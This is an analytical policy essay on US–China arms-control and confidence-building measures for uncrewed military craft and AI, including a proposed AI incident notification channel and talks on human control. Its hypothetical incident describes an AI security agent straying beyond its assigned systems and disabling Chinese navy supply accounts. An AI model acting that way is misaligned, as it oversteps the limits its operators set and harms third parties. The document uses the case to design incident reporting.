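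The latest version is less ambitious. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after two years as a Pentagon official, mainly describes a forum where governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. It could grow out of the US–Chinese maritime talks. He expects it to work best in peacetime and credits the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". A forum is easier to agree on than a set of rules, but governments would find it much harder to check what they are told about software than to check a ship's course.

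Off-limits areas would be the hardest part to negotiate. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarized zones, airliner routes, disputed waters and other countries' exclusive economic zones, but concede that the most dangerous places are those where governments disagree about ownership. Keeping autonomous craft out of China's exclusive economic zone would give Beijing part of what it has long demanded, so Washington would probably refuse. Under Shugart's version, the two sides would define types of area where uncrewed craft go unarmed, and either could announce such an area when tension rose, so they wouldn't need to agree on a permanent map.

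Horowitz and Scharre also consider a government declaring on its own that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy did the same, none of these ships would start a fight. But this depends on software that can reliably recognize an attack. A ship that misidentified a signal flare as a missile would fire first, even though it was programmed only to fire back.

### The drone over the Black Sea

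On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone in international airspace, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). They dumped fuel on the drone, and one struck its propeller. General James Hecker, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said the collision nearly brought down both aircraft, The Maritime Executive reported. The Russian pilot could therefore have died, even though the drone had no crew.

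Russia's defense ministry denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after maneuvering sharply. According to The Conversation, it also complained that the drone was flying toward Russia's borders with its transponder off. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) quotes the ministry's claim that the drone had violated a "temporary airspace regime", which Russia had declared for its war in Ukraine.

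Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian fighters' conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement tells aircraft commanders to approach the other side's aircraft with great caution, but it defines an aircraft as a manned military craft. The Russian pilots were commanders in the ordinary sense and could have obeyed the rule, but it did not require them to show this caution toward a drone. Deleting "manned" from the definition would close that gap.

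It is much less clear that the change would have prevented the collision. Shugart doubts it in the CNAS report, because a state can break such an agreement when it wants to. The US Air Force said in a statement quoted by The War Zone that the incident showed "a lack of competence", which suggests the pilots meant to harass the drone but not to hit it. A rule would hardly have stopped pilots with orders to harass, though a minimum distance might have kept them from flying so close.

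The absence of a crew probably does not explain the harassment either. General Mark Milley described a recent pattern of more aggressive Russian behavior, and Defense One (2023) recalled two cases from June 2021 that involved crewed ships. Russia said it had fired warning shots near a British warship, and the next day its aircraft made what the Netherlands called mock attacks on a Dutch one. But none of the Russian aircraft hit the ships, so a crew may still make pilots more careful.

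Drones have one advantage in a dispute because they record what happens to them. The MQ-9's camera recorded 42 minutes of the encounter, and the Americans released an edited version within two days, according to European Security & Defence. Such footage would have been good evidence at a yearly naval review if the reviews had still been taking place.

### An autonomous vessel under the 1989 Agreement

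At first sight, the 1989 Agreement on dangerous military activities fits uncrewed craft better than the 1972 agreement. Its definitions of "equipment" and "aircraft" in the United Nations Treaty Series text do not mention a crew. If Washington and Moscow had designated the Black Sea as a Special Caution Area, the ban on hampering the other side's forces there could have covered the MQ-9.

However, most of the duties fall on "personnel", whom the text defines as individuals. Several provisions would need new wording to cover an American autonomous patrol boat that loses its satellite link in the Bering Sea, makes a navigation error and enters Russian waters.

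| Provision in the 1989 text | Difficulty with the patrol boat | Possible new wording |
|---|---|---|
| A ship is a warship or auxiliary ship | Other legal texts define a warship as having a crew | "whether or not anyone is aboard" |
| Rules apply near the other side's "personnel and equipment" | Only equipment may be nearby | "personnel or equipment" |
| Entry must result from force majeure or unintentional acts by personnel | A software error may be neither | Add any entry that no person ordered |
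| Personnel who know they may cross the border must call | Nobody aboard knows anything | The unit operating the boat must call when it loses track of it |
| A commander is the individual with authority over the craft | One officer ashore may command dozens | Name a duty officer whom the other side can reach |
| The host must care for arriving personnel and protect "their equipment" | No personnel arrive | The owner may ask for the boat back |

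The definition of a ship is less of a problem than it seems. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) requires a crew for warships and military aircraft, but not for auxiliary aircraft. A government could similarly argue that its uncrewed boat is an auxiliary ship, which the 1989 text also covers. The definition of a commander is also flexible, since it requires only an individual with authority, who need not be aboard.

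Software errors are a more serious problem. The 1989 negotiators were thinking of a storm, a broken engine or a lost pilot. If the patrol boat's software routes it through Russian waters as a shortcut, nothing has broken and no person has made a navigational mistake. The Russians could say that the entry was deliberate, which the agreement does not cover. The Americans would answer that nobody had chosen the route, but they could prove this only by letting a rival examine their software and its records.

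The text also gives weak guidance on what happens to the boat afterwards, because all the host's duties toward a stray craft depend on a crew arriving. A captured drone is valuable to intelligence officers, so the host would be strongly tempted to keep it. Shugart writes that under the 2014 US–Chinese rules, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but that the rules' definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. A Chinese captain could use that gap to justify another seizure like the one in 2016.

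Jamming is a bigger problem for uncrewed craft than for crewed ones, because a captain who loses contact with headquarters can still command his ship, whereas a remotely controlled boat loses the person steering it. The 1989 Agreement's rule on command networks is broad enough to include a drone's control link, but it is weaker than the agreement's rule on lasers. Shugart proposes that both sides avoid interfering with the sensors and control links of uncrewed craft. A navy that expects to face swarms of drones in a war will be reluctant to accept that, though it might agree to it in peacetime.

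### How a machine could answer a radio warning

A Russian patrol ship that saw an uncrewed American boat approaching would call it on 156.8 MHz, the frequency that the 1989 Agreement prescribes for ships. If the satellite link worked, the boat could relay the call to an officer ashore, who would answer through the boat's transmitter. The Russian captain might never notice that nobody was aboard. Existing rules allow this if the boat carries the right radio. Shugart warns that many uncrewed craft may not carry one, and he wants the two sides to agree on working frequencies for them.

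Without the link, the boat would have to answer by itself. It could send a prepared message with its call sign, its course, a statement that it has no crew, and instructions for reaching its owners. The 1989 Agreement's set phrases would help, because a short list of standard questions and replies leaves less room for misunderstanding than open conversation. Ships and aircraft can also broadcast their identity and position digitally, and according to Shugart, a rival can check these broadcasts against its own radar. But operators will often want a surveillance drone to stay silent, and Russia cited the MQ-9's silence as grounds for suspicion.

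It is harder to decide whether the boat should follow instructions than whether it can understand them. If it followed every instruction on an open frequency, anyone with a transmitter could direct it to where they could capture it, but if it ignored them all, it would look hostile. The 1989 Agreement's wording suits this case well because it only requires a crew that has strayed to "take into consideration" instructions that fit the circumstances. A sensible default would be for the boat to turn back toward the high seas whenever it receives a warning it cannot verify. This would be a reasonable response to a real warning and would do little harm if the warning was false.

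Shugart also wants a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and no longer responds to its operators. Ships that cannot maneuver as the rules require already use a similar signal at night, two red lights, one above the other. But a navy that announces a runaway drone also invites its rival to seize or sink it. The rival might also suspect that the announcement is an excuse for a deliberate intrusion. Horowitz sees the same difficulty with software in general, because it is hard to convince anyone that a program's action was an accident.

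### What an observer can and cannot see

The main technical objection to rules for autonomous craft is that a camera can show whether a patrol boat carries a gun, but not whether a person or a program decides when to fire it. This is most a problem for markings. Horowitz and Scharre compare a marking to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, but the missiles are physical evidence, while a light that means "autonomous" is only a claim. A navy might switch the light on to make rivals believe that the boat will fire back automatically, or leave it off to avoid questions. Even a light used honestly could mislead, because many craft change modes during a mission and their operators have sometimes misunderstood what the craft would do.

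The best rules would regulate how craft behave, whatever controls them. As Horowitz and Scharre point out, other governments can see how a drone behaves even though they cannot see its code. The 1972 agreement also relied on visible behavior. American officers could not read a Soviet captain's orders, but they could photograph his ship cutting across a carrier's bow and complain about it at the next review.

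Fixed distances, which Soviet negotiators favored and the U.S. Navy rejected in 1972, are probably the better rule for uncrewed craft. The Navy preferred general standards of conduct, which trained officers can apply with judgment. But an instruction to use "the greatest caution and prudence" is hard to program and harder to test, whereas a program can easily keep a boat at least 500 meters from any warship, and radar can show whether it did.

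Rules of conduct are less useful for predicting what an uncrewed craft will do in a situation nobody has yet seen. Its past behavior reveals little about how it will react if a warship comes within 50 meters or fires a flare. In the CNAS report, Shugart notes that an adversary may harass an uncrewed craft to learn how its makers programmed it or how its operators are trained. Limits on close approaches would therefore protect this information as well as the vessels, which could give both navies a selfish reason to observe these limits.

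Software updates would make yearly reviews less reliable. Suppose the Chinese navy complains about how American drone boats cross its ships' paths, and the Americans promise a correction. The Americans could fix every boat overnight, much faster than they could retrain hundreds of crews. They could also undo the change a month later, or introduce a new fault without noticing. The delegations would then be reviewing a year of encounters with software that might no longer be in use. It would help to record when each side changed how its craft behave near other ships, and working-level officers could meet after a major update, before the annual session. Neither step would require disclosing code, but the other side would still have to judge the correction by watching the boats.

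The last objection is that safer rules could encourage leaders to take more risks. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that leaders may take more risks when they believe fewer lives are at stake, though they might also become more cautious if they regard AI as unusually dangerous. If a government also expects no serious consequences, it may send drones where it would never send a pilot. Chinese strategists already make this argument about rules for crewed ships.

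Shugart partly welcomes the greater willingness to risk machines. In a crisis, a government could destroy a drone to show resolve without killing anyone, and the other government could accept the loss without retaliating. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. The aftermath of the Black Sea collision gives this idea some support, since the United States protested and released its footage but did not retaliate with force. The arrangement works only if both governments value the lost machine about equally and can tell that it was uncrewed, because a commander who mistakes a crewed boat for a drone would kill people when he meant only to show resolve.

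Shugart's exercises with a hypothetical crisis suggested that governments might set the rules aside when tension was highest so that they could use drones in this way. His fuller agreement would explicitly let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the ban on nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it wished. Leaving the 1989 Agreement, by contrast, takes six months' written notice. The exemption might make the deal easier to sign, but a captain who met an unfamiliar drone during a crisis would first have to find out whether the rules still applied to it.

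## A warning line for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. While a captain who meets an uncrewed boat can at least see it, a country harmed by an AI system through a computer network may know only that something has stopped working, and has to guess who caused it and why.

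### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

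The White House released the American text late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text within a day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American text calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

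American officials use "super intelligence" for the whole field, so the difference in names is probably harmless. But the term usually means a system far more capable than people, and a literal reader could think an "SI incident" excludes the ordinary AI agents most likely to cause one. The American text does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and neither does the Chinese text. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

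The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, said that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This disagreement need not delay a message line, because the line creates no rules for anyone's models.

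### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he described as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the exchange as set for that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary *What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026).

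By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent leads the American side, according to four people who spoke to Reuters in July. He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, is the likely Chinese lead, but Beijing has not confirmed this. On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry told them to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

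The armed forces do not seem to take part. The Chinese text covers them separately, after its eight numbered items, with a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". The military working group on that subject met in Washington on 2–3 November. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that account nor Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) mentions AI.

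Defense ministries were also missing from an earlier attempt, the talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's list of the delegations, in Watson's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), names no defense ministry on either side, although the meeting focused on military uses of AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side had staffed them.

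Putting the new channel under the trade talks should make it less likely to be suspended. China has repeatedly suspended military contacts to show anger over Taiwan, but both leaders want the trade talks to continue. The dialogue has already withstood one trade dispute, when the leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on AI chips. But if an AI system disrupted a military network, trade officials would be poorly placed to reach the people who need the message.

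### A telephone for leaders or an office for messages

Journalists compared the September agreement to a Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The comparison is misleading, partly because the 1963 hotline carried text rather than speech. Bessent also described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, which sounds more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

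A leaders' hotline is for a crisis that both governments already know about. Leaders use it to bargain, reassure each other or ask for time, and anyone who wants it used must first persuade a president that the matter warrants a call. A notification office employs duty officers who send short messages in an agreed format, mostly about events no president will hear about. They can act before a crisis exists, but they cannot negotiate.

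Christian Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare, 2024) draws on the 1963 US–Soviet hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Ruhl describes how slow diplomacy was before the hotline. In 1962 the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and the ambassador could only pray that he would not stop on the way. Ruhl also proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement, which required each government to warn the other immediately about certain nuclear incidents. The AI agreement would cover civilian and military systems, and messages could travel over a new line or existing ones.

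The two scenarios in Ruhl's article need different channels. In the first, an American autonomous craft in the South China Sea loses contact with its swarm, and the U.S. military wants Chinese forces to know that whatever the craft does next is unintended. A duty officer could send that message in a few lines. In the second, China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country is gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments would have to decide together what to do, perhaps within minutes. A standard form would be of little use for that, so they would need a hotline with technical experts on the line.

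Ruhl also proposes that governments give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. These notices would be the closest equivalent of missile launch notices and would give the office regular work, but governments are much less likely to agree to them. A launch notice reveals little that satellites would not detect anyway, whereas a competitor can learn from the date and size of a training run how far ahead a company is. In 2024 Ruhl could cite an American rule that required companies to report large training runs to their own government, but Trump revoked the order behind it in 2025.

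Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warns against expecting too much from the September agreement. The agreement does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or provide for enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore judges it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. Lack of enforcement is normal for such measures, and the US–Soviet launch agreement had no penalties either. The lack of detail is more worrying, because the Cold War agreements depended on details such as which areas a notice had to name and how many hours ahead it had to be given.

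Three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping US–Chinese framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, including a way to communicate about incidents, shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. Like the Americans, she worries that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

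### A hypothetical incident

The case below, with its threshold, deadlines and form, is the author's own illustration. Neither government has published anything like it.

At 02:00 Greenwich time, an AI agent run by an American security company is shutting down servers that criminals have used to attack the company's customers. One of the servers belongs to a Chinese shipping contractor. The agent finds passwords there to a Chinese navy supply network, treats that network as part of the criminals' equipment and begins disabling accounts. By 02:20, officers at a fleet headquarters in southern China cannot order fuel or spare parts. They trace the connection to the United States. An American destroyer is due to pass through the Taiwan Strait that day.

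The Chinese commander could reasonably suspect that someone is crippling his supplies before an attack. According to a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, governments could easily mistake such cyber incidents for intentional escalation because the major powers trust each other so little. The American president cannot reassure anyone, because nobody in Washington knows what has happened. At 02:45 an engineer at the company notices that the agent has left its assigned systems and stops it. The company calls the government at 03:15, and a duty officer sends a notice to Beijing at 03:50.

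A workable rule might be for a government to send a notice when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system operated from its territory has entered or disrupted another country's military or essential civilian networks without orders from anyone in authority. Requiring proof could delay the notice by weeks. The rule leaves out chatbot errors, ordinary software failures and laboratory accidents that harm nobody abroad, though a government could report these voluntarily.

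The two governments may struggle to agree even on this. Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a threat to Communist Party rule, so Chinese officials might want a notice when an American chatbot spreads forbidden political material. Washington would hardly call that an incident. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, says in *What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?* that the two sides should first settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also asks which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report one.

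After discovering the problem, the company would have one hour to tell its government, which would then have one more hour to send the first notice. The receiving office would confirm receipt within ten minutes. An update would follow six hours after the first notice, and a fuller account after three days. On the American side, the obvious sender is the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already handles cyber notices. The Treasury could still lead the talks. China has no publicly known equivalent of the center. Whichever office it chose would need a direct link to the armed forces, which might otherwise prepare for war without having seen the notice.

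| Field | What the sender states | The 03:50 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Type and time | First notice, update, question, closing report or test | First notice |
| Status | Continuing, stopped or unknown | Stopped at 02:45 |
| Systems affected | Kind of network, with internet addresses where known | A supply network in southern China, possibly military; list attached |
| Operator | Armed forces, other government body, company, private person or unknown; a name is optional | An American company |
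| Authority | Whether anyone ordered the action, and how sure the sender is | The company did not; checks within government continue |
| Steps taken | What the sender has done to stop the harm | The company has shut down the agent and saved its records |
| Request | Anything the recipient could usefully do | Keep records; check for accounts still disabled |
| Next message | A time and a contact | Update by 09:50; duty officer's number |

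The form omits the agent's instructions and the design of the model, which the company would fight to keep secret. It also omits how the agent got in. Chinese technicians would want that information most, but American intelligence agencies might object to sharing it if they were using the same weakness.

The victim will often notice an incident first, so the form also allows for a question. Chinese officers could have sent one at 02:30, listing the American addresses and asking what was going on. The side that receives a question should have a duty to investigate, so the laser rule in the 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement is a better model than the agreement's weaker rule on command networks.

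### Speed and missing facts

A notice that arrives 90 minutes after the network fails cannot prevent the failure, and an AI agent can do a great deal of harm in that time. Ruhl warns that fighting at machine speed may escape human control. The notice can still affect China's response, because people usually need hours to decide whether to retaliate. But the notice would come too late if China had authorized its own AI systems to retaliate automatically. A warning line therefore depends on both governments leaving time for a person to read the warning.

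The company's monitoring software could avoid some of the delay by alerting the duty office automatically. A person there would then decide whether to tell Beijing. Letting the software notify Beijing directly would save perhaps another few minutes but risk false alarms between two nuclear powers.

Private companies pose a harder problem. During the Cold War, the government that sent a launch notice also owned the missile, but a government reporting an AI incident would know only what the company told it. The company might delay because it fears lawsuits or losing customers, or because it hopes nobody abroad noticed. The one-hour rule would therefore need a domestic law behind it, which would help the channel more than any equipment. Protecting companies that report promptly and leaving their names out of the notice would also help.

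Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, thinks his state could move faster than the federal government and build trust through its own rules. California could require companies based there, including many of the leading American developers, to report incidents, but it cannot run a warning line to the Chinese armed forces.

It is also unclear which country should report. According to EconoTimes' summary, Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". But a criminal in a third country may run a published Chinese model on rented computers, and the developer may not know about it or be able to stop it. Bessent already complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The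 illustrative threshold gives the duty to report to the country from which someone operates the system, because its government has the best chance of stopping it. The developer's country could be asked for technical help.

The cause will often be unclear at first. An agent may have malfunctioned, followed a careless instruction or been taken over by an intruder. The first notice should therefore report what the sender has observed and leave explanations for later updates. A government that calls an event an accident and has to retract this the next day will be harder to believe next time.

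### False notices and unanswered ones

A government could attack a network and then blame a runaway AI agent. No notification form can rule this out, but a false notice still has to contain claims the recipient can test, such as when the activity stopped and which addresses it came from.

The value of an accident notice depends on how often governments send false ones. Suppose Chinese analysts initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose Washington sends a notice after 80 percent of real accidents and a false one after 20 percent of attacks. A notice would then lower the analysts' estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent. If Washington sent false notices after 80 percent of its attacks, the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

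The same figures also show a drawback. If no notice comes, the chance of an attack rises to 80 percent. Once governments expect notices, silence looks like a sign of guilt, even when a company just hasn't found its own mistake yet. The question form partly remedies this, since a government that has heard nothing can ask before drawing a conclusion.

Governments would be most reluctant to report their own secret operations. Suppose an American intelligence agency had sent the agent into the naval network to copy files, and the agent began disabling accounts against its orders. To report this honestly, the United States would have to admit to espionage. The form lets the sender list the operator as "unknown", but a government that knew the operator would be lying. The form could also offer "not stated" as an option, though Chinese officials would guess what that meant. They might still prefer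 such a message to none, much as American and Soviet commanders in Germany put up with patrols they knew were spying. Many intelligence chiefs would probably still choose not to report, and this may be the most dangerous gap in the design.

A notice should also not entitle its sender to forgiveness. China could accept that the agent had acted without orders and still demand compensation, or complain at the next session of the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for governments that fail to report. Washington is unlikely to accept formal penalties, but yearly reviews like the navies' could put some pressure on a government that stayed silent, and would also create a record. As the Chinese account argues, without notices the governments cannot build up cases and learn from them how the risks are changing.

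China may also not answer, as in 2023, when it refused the American defense secretary's call about the balloon. This is less of a problem for a written notice than for a telephone call, because the notice delivers its information even if no one replies. The receiving officer only has to confirm that it arrived, as on the text line that Freeman and McFarland recommend, and does not have to say whether the network was military or how badly it was damaged. The sender would still not know whether anyone important had read it.

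Routine test messages, like those the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange, would help with the first part of this problem. Even one a day would show whether anyone was answering the AI line. If Beijing stopped responding, Washington would find out while no incident was under way and could complain or arrange another route. Serious AI incidents may be rare, so the tests would also keep the office in practice.

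A successful test shows only that the message reached the duty officer. A real notice could still get lost inside the government, as the Norwegian rocket notice did in 1995. The two offices could therefore run an announced drill twice a year, in which each passes a mock notice to its military cyber command and records how long that takes. They would not need to share the times. Each government would learn how slow its own system was, and officers in both commands would have seen the form before a real notice arrived.

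## Talks on AI doctrine, testing and human control

A government can learn from a warning line that something has gone wrong, but not how a rival's AI systems are supposed to work. Chinese and American officers would also want to know which decisions the other side's commanders leave to software, how engineers test it and who can stop it. Military chiefs questioned each other in this way about tanks and war plans in Vienna in 1990. The United States and China hold no regular official talks of this kind on military AI, so most proposals come from researchers and former officials.

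### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running attempt is an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese specialists. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run it since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Participants in such meetings, which diplomats call Track II, do not speak for their governments but can carry ideas back to them.

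The two teams wrote separate glossaries of AI terms so that each could see exactly what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that they had not agreed on a joint glossary by October 2025. Separate glossaries at least show disagreements that a compromise text might hide, such as the two meanings of "doctrine" that divided East and West before Vienna.

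The participants also had to decide what to discuss first. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI crisis into four phases: a trigger, such as a software error or a government's reckless use of a system; the system's action; the harm it does; and the injured country's response, which may involve AI systems that can also fail. Ranking these dangers by risk would require knowing how likely each one is, and Sisson finds no accepted way to estimate that. The alternatives are to count foreseeable scenarios or to start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to start with nearly ready systems while watching the less mature ones. This seems the most practical choice, because officers would be discussing equipment they may soon encounter.

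Several specialists have proposed agenda items, including Sun and former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, who both replied to Sisson, and Qi Haotian, who wrote the military chapter of the Tsinghua report. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai also proposes items in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), as does Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

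| Question | Proposal | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| What may machines decide? | A person must authorize any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime | Kahl |
| | Human control of nuclear command and lethal targeting, with more autonomy for logistics and some surveillance | Sun |
| How do engineers test the systems? | Exchange testing principles and documents about procedures, but not code | Kahl |
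| | Perhaps later, limited sharing of testing practices and safety information | Qi |
| What can people override? | Discuss kill switches, and parallel systems so that one failure does not disable everything | Jiang |
| | Discuss automatic "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation | Kimball |
| Who investigates failures? | Procedures for emergencies involving uncrewed craft and satellites, perhaps modeled on civil aviation | Jiang |
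| | Logs that sort errors by type and effect | Sun |

### The paired papers of September 2026

About two weeks before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Sisson and Jiang, who had both taken part in the dialogue, published Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of papers. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they want to keep either country's machines from starting a cyberattack on the other's nuclear command system. The country under attack could hardly tell whether the attack had been ordered or resulted from a malfunction.

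Sisson and Jiang propose different limits on AI. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

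Sisson's rule would still allow a president to order a cyberattack on nuclear command. In his May paper, Jiang suggested that the two governments explore promises never to hack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command or corrupt their data. Kahl, an American, also wants both sides to promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command, so the disagreement is not simply between an American view and a Chinese one.

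Sisson's rule would be easier for armed forces to accept, because it leaves their options open. It would do less to reassure Chinese strategists, who fear American plans to disable missiles before launch, partly by cutting their links to commanders. It could also make a malfunction look worse, because Chinese leaders who believed that only a person could start such an attack might mistake a runaway program for an order from Washington. Jiang acknowledges that a broader promise would be difficult in practice, because many parts of nuclear command networks also serve civilian or conventional military purposes, so an attacker may not know what it is hitting.

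### One phrase, several degrees of control

In his September paper, Jiang also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warns, both countries could use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy.

A government could describe any of three arrangements for a ship's air defense system as human control, since in each a person approves the shot, supervises the system or sets its limits. If a person is "in the loop", the software picks a target and waits for a sailor's approval. If a person is "on the loop", the system fires by itself unless the sailor stops it in time. If a person is "out of the loop", an officer has set limits beforehand, such as an area and a type of target, and the software selects and fires on targets within them. If the sailor fails to respond, only the system that needs approval holds its fire.

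Even when a system requires human approval, the person may have little real control. Sun argues that in many systems the person's role has shrunk to a formality, and he wants governments to be able to demonstrate that control is real. Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own and may choose only from the options it lists. Speed makes this worse, because a sailor with one second per target would probably approve everything. CNAS (2021) describes fears of combat too fast for people to follow, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar".

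Official language leaves much of this open. As Qi notes, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not set one level for every weapon. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that the Chinese military's newspaper regularly assures readers that machines may draft options while commanders keep final authority. Lim doubts that the military can keep this promise.

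In China, "human control" also concerns which humans are in control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, find that Chinese writing on the subject prioritizes control led by the Communist Party and is deliberately ambiguous. Jiang says the nuclear pledge is meant to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions. An American engineer might judge human control by whether an operator can refuse a bad recommendation, but an official worried about disobedience could see an operator who refuses as the problem.

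Officers could avoid arguing over what the phrase means by working through the same hypothetical case and answering the same questions: what the operator sees, how long he has, what happens if he does nothing, and who can stop the system after it loses contact. Peer Lange's proposal before Vienna avoided a dispute over definitions in much the same way.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes another alternative to vague promises: a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. It points out that hidden errors can spread through a system whether or not a person is in the loop. The argument is sound, but the limit would be hard to use. Sun thinks the probability of AI failures in military settings can't be calculated because there isn't enough data. A rival also couldn't check a government's estimate.

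### Official statements from 2024 to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted by Lonergan. Reaching the agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The agreement covers the final decision but not the warnings, analysis and lists of options that reach a president beforehand. Qi argues that these inputs are the harder problem, because militaries are embedding AI at many points in the systems that inform leaders.

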